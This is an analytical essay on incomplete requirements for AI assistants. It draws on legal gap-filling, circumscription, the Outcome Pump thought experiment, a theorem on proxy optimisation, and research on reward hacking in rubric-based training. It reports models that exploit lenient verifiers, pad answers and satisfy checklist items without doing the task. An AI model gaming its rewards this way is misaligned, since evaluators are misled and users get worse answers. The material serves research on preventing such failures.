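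The two requirements are complete because somebody has decided that only the program's output counts. A program could satisfy both and still take a week to run, or overwrite the user's original data. Decisions about what counts can also determine whether a set of rules has a gap. Chiassoni considers two tax rules, that citizens must pay income tax and that farmers must not. If lacking a property counts as relevant, the rules have a gap for people who are neither citizens nor farmers. If only having a property counts, these people fall outside the rules altogether, and there is no gap.

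By a similar convention, nothing relevant exists in a puzzle beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. In one puzzle that McCarthy discusses, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A person who proposes walking to a bridge upstream has misunderstood the exercise, although the text does not rule out a bridge. But if six people asked for help crossing a real river, it would be worth checking for a bridge. A documents folder is much more like the real river, because it can always contain something the user did not mention.

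Formal methods do not remove this difficulty. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a flawless formal specification for a messy real-world application is often harder to write than the application itself. Verified code also has to exchange data with unverified components, such as databases.

A user might instead try to complete the list with a catch-all item, such as "and the action must do nothing else I would object to". If "object to" means what the user would object to after understanding the action and its effects, then every action that passes is in the intended set by definition. The catch-all also makes the other necessary items redundant. For example, if the user would object to losing a file that has no backup, the catch-all already rules out deleting it, so the list doesn't need a separate item about backups.

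But the catch-all does not help the assistant work out which actions pass. McCarthy discusses a similar clause, that people can use a tool for its intended purpose unless something prevents it. Taken literally, this means only that they can use it unless they can't. To apply the catch-all to a monthly template, the assistant must think of regular use as a possible objection, find out that the user opens the file every month, and judge that the user would mind losing it. The catch-all makes the list complete only by relying on the assistant's general inference, so two assistants with different knowledge could apply the same item to the same file and reach opposite answers.

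The catch-all clause is still worth including. McCarthy notes that "unless something prevents it" is empty when taken literally but useful in practice, because it suggests making a plan to use the tool. Similarly, an assistant can infer from a catch-all that the user has other wishes, so meeting the listed items is not enough.

### Ways to read silence

When the rules don't settle a case, an assistant can treat the action as permitted, treat it as forbidden, ask the user, or infer what the user would want.

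The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that law has no gaps, because whatever the law does not forbid, it permits. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permitted" is ambiguous. Ratti and Rodríguez distinguish negative permission, where no rule forbids an action, from positive permission, where a rule allows it. If Kelsen meant negative permission, his principle is the tautology "what no rule forbids, no rule forbids". If he meant positive permission, it is a substantive rule that a legal system may or may not contain. Sucar, in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, finds such a rule in Argentina's constitution.

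If an assistant deletes some files and reports that nothing in its instructions prohibited this, it has shown only negative permission, meaning the absence of a prohibition. The user may or may not have allowed the deletion.

Sucar writes that a closure rule should ideally settle every open case without creating new contradictions. "What is not forbidden is permitted" can create contradictions if a system applies it to cases described too broadly. For example, the assistant's only prohibition concerns files that colleagues use, so no rule forbids deleting recent files in general. If the assistant concludes that it may delete recent files, that permission includes recent files that colleagues use, which it must keep. The assistant can avoid the contradiction by applying the closure rule only to cases that specify all three properties.

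Treating silence as prohibition also needs care. The user has not expressly allowed the assistant to keep or delete recent, private files, but it must do one or the other, so the closure rule has to specify a default. Keeping a file is the natural choice because the user can still delete it later. The choice is less obvious if a full disk is about to stop the company's payroll system.

Referring a question back differs from answering no. In Sucar's example, one person asks a judge to stop another from cycling in a park, and no rule covers cycling there. If the judge dismisses the complaint, the cyclist may ride. If the law tells judges to decline such cases, neither person gets an answer and the dispute goes on. An assistant that asks about a file is closer to the judge who declines the case, although it has to keep the file while it waits for an answer.

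Inference can take several forms. Under Argentina's Civil Code, judges must decide every case before them, and when no law covers a case they must look to the spirit of the law, similar laws and general principles. As the parental-leave example shows, these methods do not always produce a single answer. A user who writes "keep all photos of the children" almost certainly wants to keep the videos too, while a user who writes "keep the 2024 invoices" may be happy to lose those from 2015. The grammar of the instructions does not reveal this difference, so the assistant has to know something about families and accounts.

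### The closed-world assumption

A similar question arises in logic and databases when a fact is missing from the records. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any statement it cannot derive from its records as false. People read railway timetables this way when they see no train listed at 3 a.m. and conclude that none runs. Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from the records is unknown.

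The closed-world assumption is reasonable if somebody keeps the records complete. If they are incomplete, the harm depends on which facts are missing. When the backup log does not list a file, the assistant concludes that the file has no backup. If it deletes only backed-up files, it keeps that one, and a missing log entry wastes some disk space. When the access log does not show any colleague opening a file, the assistant concludes that no colleague uses it, so a missing entry may lead it to delete a file that a colleague still uses.

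Conclusions of this kind are provisional. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from some facts still follows after somebody adds more. Under the closed-world assumption, one new record can overturn an earlier conclusion, a feature that logicians call non-monotonic. McCarthy's circumscription is a formal rule for such reasoning. If A(P) states the known facts about a property P, circumscription adds

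A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

Φ can be any property. The formula means that if the known facts would still hold with Φ in place of P, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ. In effect, nothing has P unless the facts require it. For example, suppose the facts state only that A, B and C are blocks. If we take Φ to be "is A, B or C", we can conclude that there are no other blocks. If somebody adds that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

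Circumscription also handles "either-or" facts better than the closed-world assumption. Suppose the assistant knows that at least one of two files is a signed contract, but not which. It can't derive that the first file is a contract, so under the closed-world assumption it concludes that the first file isn't one. It concludes the same about the second. Together these conclusions contradict what it knows, and if it checked the files one at a time, it could delete both. McCarthy works through an equivalent example with two blocks. Under circumscription, the assistant concludes that one of the two files is the only contract, but not which one, so it has reason to keep both until it finds out.

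McCarthy describes the results of circumscription as conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones. A program can act on such a conjecture at once or first look for more facts that might overturn it.

### What each closure rule costs

Suppose 490 of the new user's 1,000 files fall into the three unsettled cases. The user wouldn't mind losing some of them, such as installers that anyone can download again.

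| Unsettled case | Files | User would accept deletion | User would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, no backup, private | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Recent, backed up, private | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Recent, no backup, private | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 490 | 150 | 340 |

The next table compares the closure rules when the assistant deletes every file it concludes it may delete. The comparison assumes that the user answers questions correctly and that inference is right for 90% of the files in each group.

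| Treatment of unsettled files | Wrongly deleted | Needlessly kept | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 340 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Referred to the user | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| Inferred | 34 | 15 | 0 |

At ten seconds a question, the user would spend about 82 minutes answering, and the disk space may not be worth that much time. The assistant could ask one question for each case instead, but then no answer would be right for every file. If the user allowed it to delete recent, backed-up, private files, it would wrongly delete 150 of them. If the user refused, the assistant would needlessly keep 100.

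Inference leads to 49 mistakes (34 wanted files lost and 15 unwanted files kept), compared with 150 unwanted files kept if the assistant forbids every unsettled deletion. If losing a wanted file is c times as bad as keeping an unwanted one, the mistakes from inference are as bad as keeping 34c + 15 unwanted files, so inference is better only if c is less than about 4. If c is 100, inference has to be right about 99.6% of the time to do as well as keeping everything.

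The assistant can treat different gaps differently. It can restore a backed-up file after a mistake, so it might use inference for the 250 recent files with backups and keep the 240 files without backups. With 90% accuracy, it would wrongly delete 15 files, all recoverable, and needlessly keep 60. Closure rules in Argentine law also vary by area, as Sucar describes. A criminal court must dismiss a charge if no law makes the act a crime, whereas a civil court faced with a gap must decide the case by analogy or from general principles.

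None of these closure rules would protect a monthly template that is old, backed up and private, because the user's first rule already settles that case. To save the template, the assistant would have to question a permission the user had explicitly given.

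## What optimisation does to requirements left off the list

A missing requirement may do little harm when a system picks a permitted action at random, because most permitted actions may meet the requirement anyway. It can do far more harm when the system picks the permitted action with the highest score. In the earlier clean-up, the user's list permitted 310 deletions, ten of which would destroy templates that the user still needed. Suppose those templates contain images that make them the ten largest files. An assistant that deletes ten of the permitted files at random has about a 72% chance of missing every template, but one that deletes the ten files that free the most space will delete all the templates.

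An incomplete list of requirements becomes more dangerous when the system searches harder. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions the list permits is disastrous and scores higher than all the others. If a system draws some permitted actions at random and carries out the one with the highest score, drawing more actions makes it more likely to carry out a disastrous one.

| Actions considered | Chance of a disaster |
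|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

If disastrous actions scored no better than others on average, the chance of choosing one would stay at 0.1% however many actions the system considered. The harm therefore depends on how many actions the system considers and on whether violating the unlisted requirement raises the score.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described an extreme case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you specify heads and toss a coin, you will see heads. You can also give the device a graded goal, so that outcomes with higher scores are less likely to trigger a reset. The device has no mind, so it can't misunderstand a request or resent it.

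In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you use a wheelchair, so you cannot go in after her. The device does not take instructions in English, so you identify your mother with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which quickly increases her distance from the centre.

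The device also has a Regret Button, and if someone presses it, the device almost always resets that future. The button is meant to catch whatever the list leaves out, but the device can detect only the press, not the regret, so a future in which a burning beam falls on you before you reach the button still passes.

If you ask a device to get your mother out of a burning building and forbid explosions, she might still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You could add that the walls must not crumble, since she would no longer be inside a building if it had no walls, and that the device must not wait for a rescue worker to carry out her body after the fire. Each rule blocks one way she could die and leaves the others open, because you object to her death and the rules describe only events that might cause it.

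Requiring that she survive would rule out all those routes at once, but it would still permit a rescue that left her badly burned or traumatised, or that killed somebody else. Yudkowsky also asks about a rescue that kills the family dog, which most people would accept but rather avoid. Any of the user's values might matter in some possible rescue, so he concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

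The original request sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would reject at once. A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building, so nobody thinks to forbid it.

Yudkowsky's essay is about how much information it takes to describe what people value, which matters for what a powerful AI would have to want. In a note added in 2024, he denied that it was about what an AI could understand or predict.

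### When likely outcomes are safe

One reader replied in the comments that people escape from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. A device that mostly picks likely outcomes would therefore usually produce an ordinary rescue.

Suppose that without the device, firefighters have a 20% chance of getting your mother 100 metres away within 20 minutes, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her that far. If the device rules out only futures in which she is less than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, a rescue remains 200,000 times as likely as such an explosion.

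The reply fails if the deadline is five seconds, because no firefighter can meet it and only strange outcomes are left. It also fails if the score favours extreme results strongly enough. If the greater distance makes the device a million times more likely to keep the explosion than the rescue, the explosion becomes five times as likely. Yudkowsky's device rewards distance without an upper limit, so its danger depends on how steeply the reward rises.

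A design called a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among ordinary actions, so a one-in-a-million disaster could rise to one in 10,000 at most. But this protects the user only if disasters are already rare among ordinary actions.

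Other readers objected that the device draws its futures from physics, and a small physical change might more easily cause an explosion than bring a fire engine early. In that case, outcomes that are ordinary for the device would look odd to a person. Language models start out closer to the safe case because pre-training makes them likely to produce the kind of text people write. Reinforcement learning then moves them away from that starting point.

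### Why unlisted attributes fall

Leaving a requirement off the list can do harm even without exotic outcomes, because the things people care about often compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In the model, a state of the world s has L attributes, and its value to the user, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute k has a lowest possible level, bₖ. The system gets a proxy, a score that depends on fewer than L attributes, and raises it as far as it can.

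Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the system settles in a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute, and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final. They point out that this outcome need not be bad, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable.

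The main theorem says when it must be bad. They call a problem u-costly if fully optimising the proxy takes the user's value to u or lower. (If the proxy approaches its maximum only intermittently, the value need only keep returning to u or below.) The theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
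2. For every u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its listed attributes, and every unlisted attribute k, there is a level B such that the problem is u-costly if bₖ is below B.

To see why the first condition leads to the second, we can start with the possible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, lowering the unlisted attribute slightly frees resources to raise a listed one. The proxy score then exceeds that of every state worth at least u, so the new state must be worth less than u. A system that keeps raising the proxy will end up in such states, whatever optimisation method it uses. The condition on bₖ ensures that the unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

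The first condition holds when returns diminish. It holds if the value gained per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, if attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and if increasing an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

### A worked case

Suppose a system divides 12 units of effort among three attributes, and the user's value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Only the first two attributes are on the list. The system starts with most of the effort on the unlisted attribute and gradually moves it to the listed ones. The last column shows the result if value is the sum of natural logarithms instead.

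| Listed | Listed | Unlisted | Proxy | Value (square roots) | Value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | No floor |

At first the proxy and the user's value rise together. The user's value peaks at 6, at the even split, but the proxy keeps rising, so the system has no reason to stop there. The final step adds only 0.02 to the proxy and lowers the user's value by 0.30, because taking the last of something usually does more harm than taking some of a large supply.

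With square roots, the loss is limited. The user ends with a value of 4.9, which is lower than at the start but higher than the 3.46 they would have if the system had put all 12 units into one attribute. With logarithms, each tenfold cut in the unlisted attribute lowers the value by about another 2.3, so the loss grows without limit as the attribute approaches zero. The theorem's model produces the same effect by letting the attribute itself fall very far.

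Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system's objective listed only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rose, levelled off and then fell. Listing any other pair of attributes also left users worse off in the end.

A strict checklist creates less of this pressure than a score does. If the list requires four units of each listed attribute, the system can stop at the even split, because a fifth unit earns nothing. But if it requires six, nothing is left for the unlisted third attribute. The pressure also returns if something else ranks the permitted actions, such as an instruction to use as few resources as possible. Rubric training is closer to the proxy in the theorem, because each additional item an answer passes raises its reward.

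### Remedies in the theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to hold unlisted attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain for the user. But in the worked case, a system that started with the attributes at 2, 2 and 8 could do nothing useful, because moving effort between the listed attributes would not help. It is also hard to build a system that avoids affecting many things nobody has named.

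The second remedy is to let the user replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system could destroy much of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the user reacts. In the worst case, the user's best choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the system reduces unlisted attributes only when this helps the listed ones, the user can list whatever currently gives the most value per unit of resource, and small steps will increase overall value. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the user to keep up, and must not interfere with the updates.

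At each stage of the combined remedy, the user lists only the two attributes that give the most and the least value per unit, and the system holds everything else fixed. In the worked case, the system would first even out one pair, giving 5, 2 and 5, then another, giving 3.5, 3.5 and 5. The value rises from 5.66 to 5.89 and then 5.98, and further steps bring it as close to 6 as the user likes.

This relies on the user noticing which attributes are running low. A user who has forgotten about the templates can't add them to the next list until something brings them to mind, and by then the assistant may have deleted them.

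### Separating bad grading from missing items

Rubric training tests these ideas in practice, but a model can raise its score in two ways. It can exploit a verifier that credits items the answer doesn't meet, or it can meet the items while neglecting something the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on about 92%. A panel of three more capable models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the grading. To look for requirements missing from the rubrics, the researchers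 compared strong models' judgments with and without the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, they took the items for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

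Separate tests on HealthBench confirmed that training with the weak verifier eventually made the answers worse. The score of the model trained with it peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

About a third of the wrongly credited items required two things, but the answer supplied only one. This supports the advice that each checklist item should test one thing. Other errors included crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or a mention of the right general topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in much the same proportions.

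### A better verifier with the same rubric

Better grading did not solve the problem of missing items. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The latter also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
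|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, which the rubrics rewarded most. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong or tedious.

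During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of content requirements met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of items about avoiding faults that were met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This resembles the worked case, with concise and accurate writing as the unlisted attribute. Viswanathan and colleagues had seen a related failure when their models wrote overviews that satisfied checklist items without doing the task.

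The researchers also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only on medical questions and with the weak verifier. The rate of wrongly credited items rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, so that problem is not limited to small models. The researchers did not test whether larger models would also lose quality under a strong verifier, and they trained each configuration only once.

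The judges were also models, and they may share blind spots. In a separate check against medical and scientific experts, panel members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement over individual items, but the check did not cover overall preferences between answers. The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. People who wanted a thorough answer might have disagreed with these judges less often about completeness and more often about length.

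The drop in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the rating scale counted errors. Answers that met more content requirements tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model may have been making more claims without becoming less reliable about each one. A patient could still be worse off with five errors in a long answer than with two in a short one.

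Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance in the rubrics as a likely but unproven explanation for the decline. A direct test would be to retrain the model with added penalties for errors and padding. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the two sets of judges disagreed less often. The decline in overall quality was also smaller on these questions, from 4.64 to 4.41, but HealthBench's rubrics can't explain that because they weren't used in training.

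### Randomly dropping items

Three methods published in autumn 2026 are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns a reward only some of the time.

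They measured the effect with a stronger judge and different benchmarks, whose rubrics shared no items with the training rubrics. The table gives average scores late in training for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Share of items dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping about 60% of the items, tested only in medicine, gave 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none. The best method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no items dropped and 16.4 points with half of them dropped.

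Stopping training at the right moment would have achieved as much in medicine, where the model trained without dropout had peaked at 31.2. Finding that moment normally requires the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in each of their main runs. But the panel also used the rubric, so the signal would not reveal that the rubric had left something out.

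Dropout can't supply a missing requirement either, because every reduced rubric is a subset of the original. In the worked case, hiding one listed attribute at random would never give the system a reason to protect the unlisted one. Dropout can still help indirectly by discouraging shortcuts, and the benchmark gains suggest that it does, though nearly all the results come from single training runs on one family of models.

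### Checking for evidence in the answer

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied a grading error they call vacuous credit, where a judge marks an item as met although the answer lacks what the item asks for. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for an item and removed the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

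In their method, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies an item, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The item's score is the lowest of the three. A vague remark about regional guidelines should therefore no longer count as asking where a patient lives.

The method also revises rubrics during training, but only to clarify their wording, without adding requirements. Missing requirements can affect the reward only through extra terms that apply to the whole answer. One caps the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims. Another multiplies the reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision.

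Suppose a padded answer has a rubric score of 0.9 and a Q of 0.2, while a focused one has a rubric score of 0.7 and a Q of 0.9. If both are well supported, the padded answer receives a reward of 0.54 and the focused one about 0.67. The extra terms could therefore counter the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, but they would not protect a requirement unrelated to these general qualities.

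Fan and Yoon report gains over ordinary rubric training of 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, and 2.5 to 3.2 points on the harder part of HealthBench. These gains reflect the whole method, including better grading of items already on the list, so they don't isolate the method's effect on requirements left off the list.

### Looking for omissions before training

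RubricArmor, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), searches directly for missing requirements. One model writes an answer meant to pass every item despite a serious fault. If the verifier gives it full marks and another model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric. The revision must lower the bad answer's score and pass a review before the next round begins. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia received full marks until the rubric gained a check for that error.

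The researchers measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine sets of comparisons, their rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When a model described possible faults without writing a faulty answer, the rubrics were right 71.7% of the time. A concrete bad answer seems to help because another model can check whether the fault is real.

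Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used the repaired rubrics to train three small models and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. Some of these tests compared whole answers without using the training rubric, which makes them more informative about omissions. One 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 to 33.6 after training on the repaired rubrics. It also rose, to 30.2, after training on the unrepaired ones, so this experiment did not reproduce the loss of quality that the repairs were meant to prevent. The researchers call their evidence on rubric exploitation "indirect".

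Like the patches to the Outcome Pump, each repair responds to a particular failure. Here the process levelled off after a few rounds, as the attacking model found fewer answers that could pass. That is encouraging, but the attacker gets at most seven rounds for each question. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained had 80 chances per question to find something the rubric had missed, because it wrote 16 answers on each of five passes through the data.

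## How unstated requirements can be inferred

Searching a checklist for omissions will not find every missing requirement, so an assistant has to infer the rest from what the user wrote and what it knows about people. People do this for one another all the time, and the philosopher Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

### What a cooperative listener supplies

Grice treats conversation as a joint activity in which each person expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires. He derives maxims from this: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. He wrote them for exchanges of information but thought they should extend to talk that directs other people's actions, which would include a request to an assistant.

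In one of Paul Grice's examples, a driver says that they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had no petrol, so the driver can assume, without being told, that it is probably open and selling some. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to free up disk space presumably wants to go on working, and can expect the assistant to realise that it should keep this week's drafts.

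An omission can also imply that the unmentioned quality is lacking. Grice imagines a teacher's reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance but doesn't mention philosophy. The teacher must have an opinion of the pupil's philosophical ability and know that the reader wants to hear it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

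Listeners may not be able to tell from the wording alone which reading is right. If someone says they "went into a house", listeners assume the house belonged to somebody else, but if someone says they "broke a finger", listeners assume the finger was the speaker's own. They can tell the difference only because they know about houses and fingers. A speaker can cancel such an assumption with a few extra words, such as "delete them even if there is no other copy".

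People also leave things out because they don't know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which usually suggests that not all athletes do. But as a reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it suggests that the speaker doesn't know. Likewise, a user who never mentions backups may not know whether the files have any.

Strictly, Grice's definition covers only what people convey by saying that something is the case. The Encyclopedia notes that commands and silences fall outside the definition, though they work in much the same way. It also lists "lack of determinacy" among the theory's problems. This is a serious problem for an assistant, which has to decide whether something was left out because it was obvious or because it was unwanted, when Grice's theory can explain either.

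### Silence as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to choose. Let p be the share of users making a certain kind of request who want some condition, and let u be the share of those users who would leave it unsaid. Suppose for now that users who don't want the condition never mention it. If a request omits the condition, the chance that the user wants it is

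P(wanted | unsaid) = pu / (pu + 1 − p).

Suppose 90% of users want to keep any file that has no other copy, and 80% of those users don't say so. Out of 100 users, 72 want this requirement but don't state it, and 10 don't state it because they don't want it. If a user doesn't mention the requirement, the chance that they want it is therefore 72 in 82, or about 88%.

Now suppose half of users want a spreadsheet listing every deleted file, but only 10% of those users would fail to ask for it. Out of 100 users, five want the spreadsheet and don't ask, and 50 don't want it. If a user doesn't ask for the spreadsheet, the chance that they want it falls from 50% to 5 in 55, or 9%.

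The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that the user wants the condition divided by the chance that they don't. Silence multiplies the odds by u, so they fall from 9 to 7.2 in the first case and from 1 to 0.1 in the second. Under these assumptions silence always lowers the odds, but only slightly when nearly everyone who wants the condition would leave it unsaid.

Users are likely to leave a condition unsaid if it is obvious, takes a long time to explain, or never occurred to them. What they leave out also depends on whom they think they are talking to. In Grice's account, a speaker can imply something only if they think the listener can work it out. Someone who takes the assistant for a simple script will probably spell out more, so if they omit a condition, that is stronger evidence that they don't want it.

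The assistant still has to weigh this chance against the harm of a mistake. If losing a wanted file is 100 times as bad as keeping an unwanted one, the assistant should delete a file only if the chance that the user wants it is below about 1%. It should therefore follow a protective condition even if there is only a 9% chance that the user wants that condition.

### Longer lists and deliberate omissions

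The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* says that to express one thing is to exclude others. A court applies the maxim when it refuses parental leave to fathers because the statute mentions only mothers. In Bayesian terms, someone who took the trouble to list many conditions would probably have listed the missing one too if they had wanted it, so u is lower.

The next table keeps the 90% share of users who want to save files that have no other copy. The values of u are invented for illustration.

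| The request | u | Chance that the user wants the condition |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.95 | 90% |
| Twelve conditions on various subjects | 0.30 | 73% |
| Twelve conditions, one of which protects only copies of contracts | 0.05 | 31% |

The last user has evidently thought about files with no other copy and chosen to protect only the contracts. One condition on a related subject can therefore be better evidence of whether an omission was deliberate than a long list of conditions on unrelated subjects.

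Adding a necessary item to a strict checklist can never permit an unwanted action that the list previously ruled out. But if the assistant also infers unstated requirements, the new item can make other omissions look deliberate, and the assistant may stop protecting something it would have protected under the shorter list.

A long list is also evidence about its writer, because someone who writes twelve careful conditions may be more likely than most people to care about files that have no other copy. If 98% of such users care, and those who care would leave the requirement out 30% of the time (u = 0.30), then the chance that a user who left it out still cares is 94%, which is higher than for the one-line request. Whether this outweighs the evidence from the omission depends on whether the items look like a complete set or like examples. The user can show that they are examples by writing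 "for example" or "among other things".

Researchers could test the maxim on language models by lengthening a request, leaving the same requirement out each time, and counting how often a model still respected it. In a related experiment, reported in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts and asked six language models to predict what it provided. Accuracy was unrelated to contract length. This does not settle the matter, because the models knew that a clause was missing and never had to decide whether its absence was deliberate.

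### Implied terms in contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract with a worker. Ideally, the contract would be complete, meaning it would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on facts it can't verify. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 has gaps, because the parties presumably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

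Authors also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to revise the contract when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gaps. Sometimes they leave out a result that is easy to measure, because rewarding it would draw effort away from results that are hard to measure. For instance, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving to prepare pupils for tests. An author who omits an item for this reason still cares about it, but wants the reader to use judgement.

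Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who are each given the job of moving boxes across a room. After the terms are settled, a vase appears in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker on the same terms walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

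Implied terms also protect the worker, who can expect not to have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Both sides can sign an incomplete contract because they have a fairly good idea of how other people would fill in what it leaves out.

A fixed rule such as "never break a vase" would not reproduce this. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, most people would accept a broken vase. But if the patients consider the vase sacred and think breaking it would hinder their recovery, the answer may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are.

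Supplying the terms a community would consider implied is a different aim from predicting what one user wants. Suppose a user wouldn't mind if a clean-up deleted a colleague's work. The deletion is then in the intended set, but most workplaces would condemn it, so an assistant that supplies implied terms would keep the files. The comparison with contracts supports protecting third parties even if the user has no wish to protect them. It is less helpful for private matters on which the community has no view, such as how a user likes to name their files.

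The penalties are also hard to apply to robots, since a robot can't lose its reputation among employers as a worker can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in a penalty for actions that the system predicts people would judge wrong. A system may be able to make such a prediction without acting on it.

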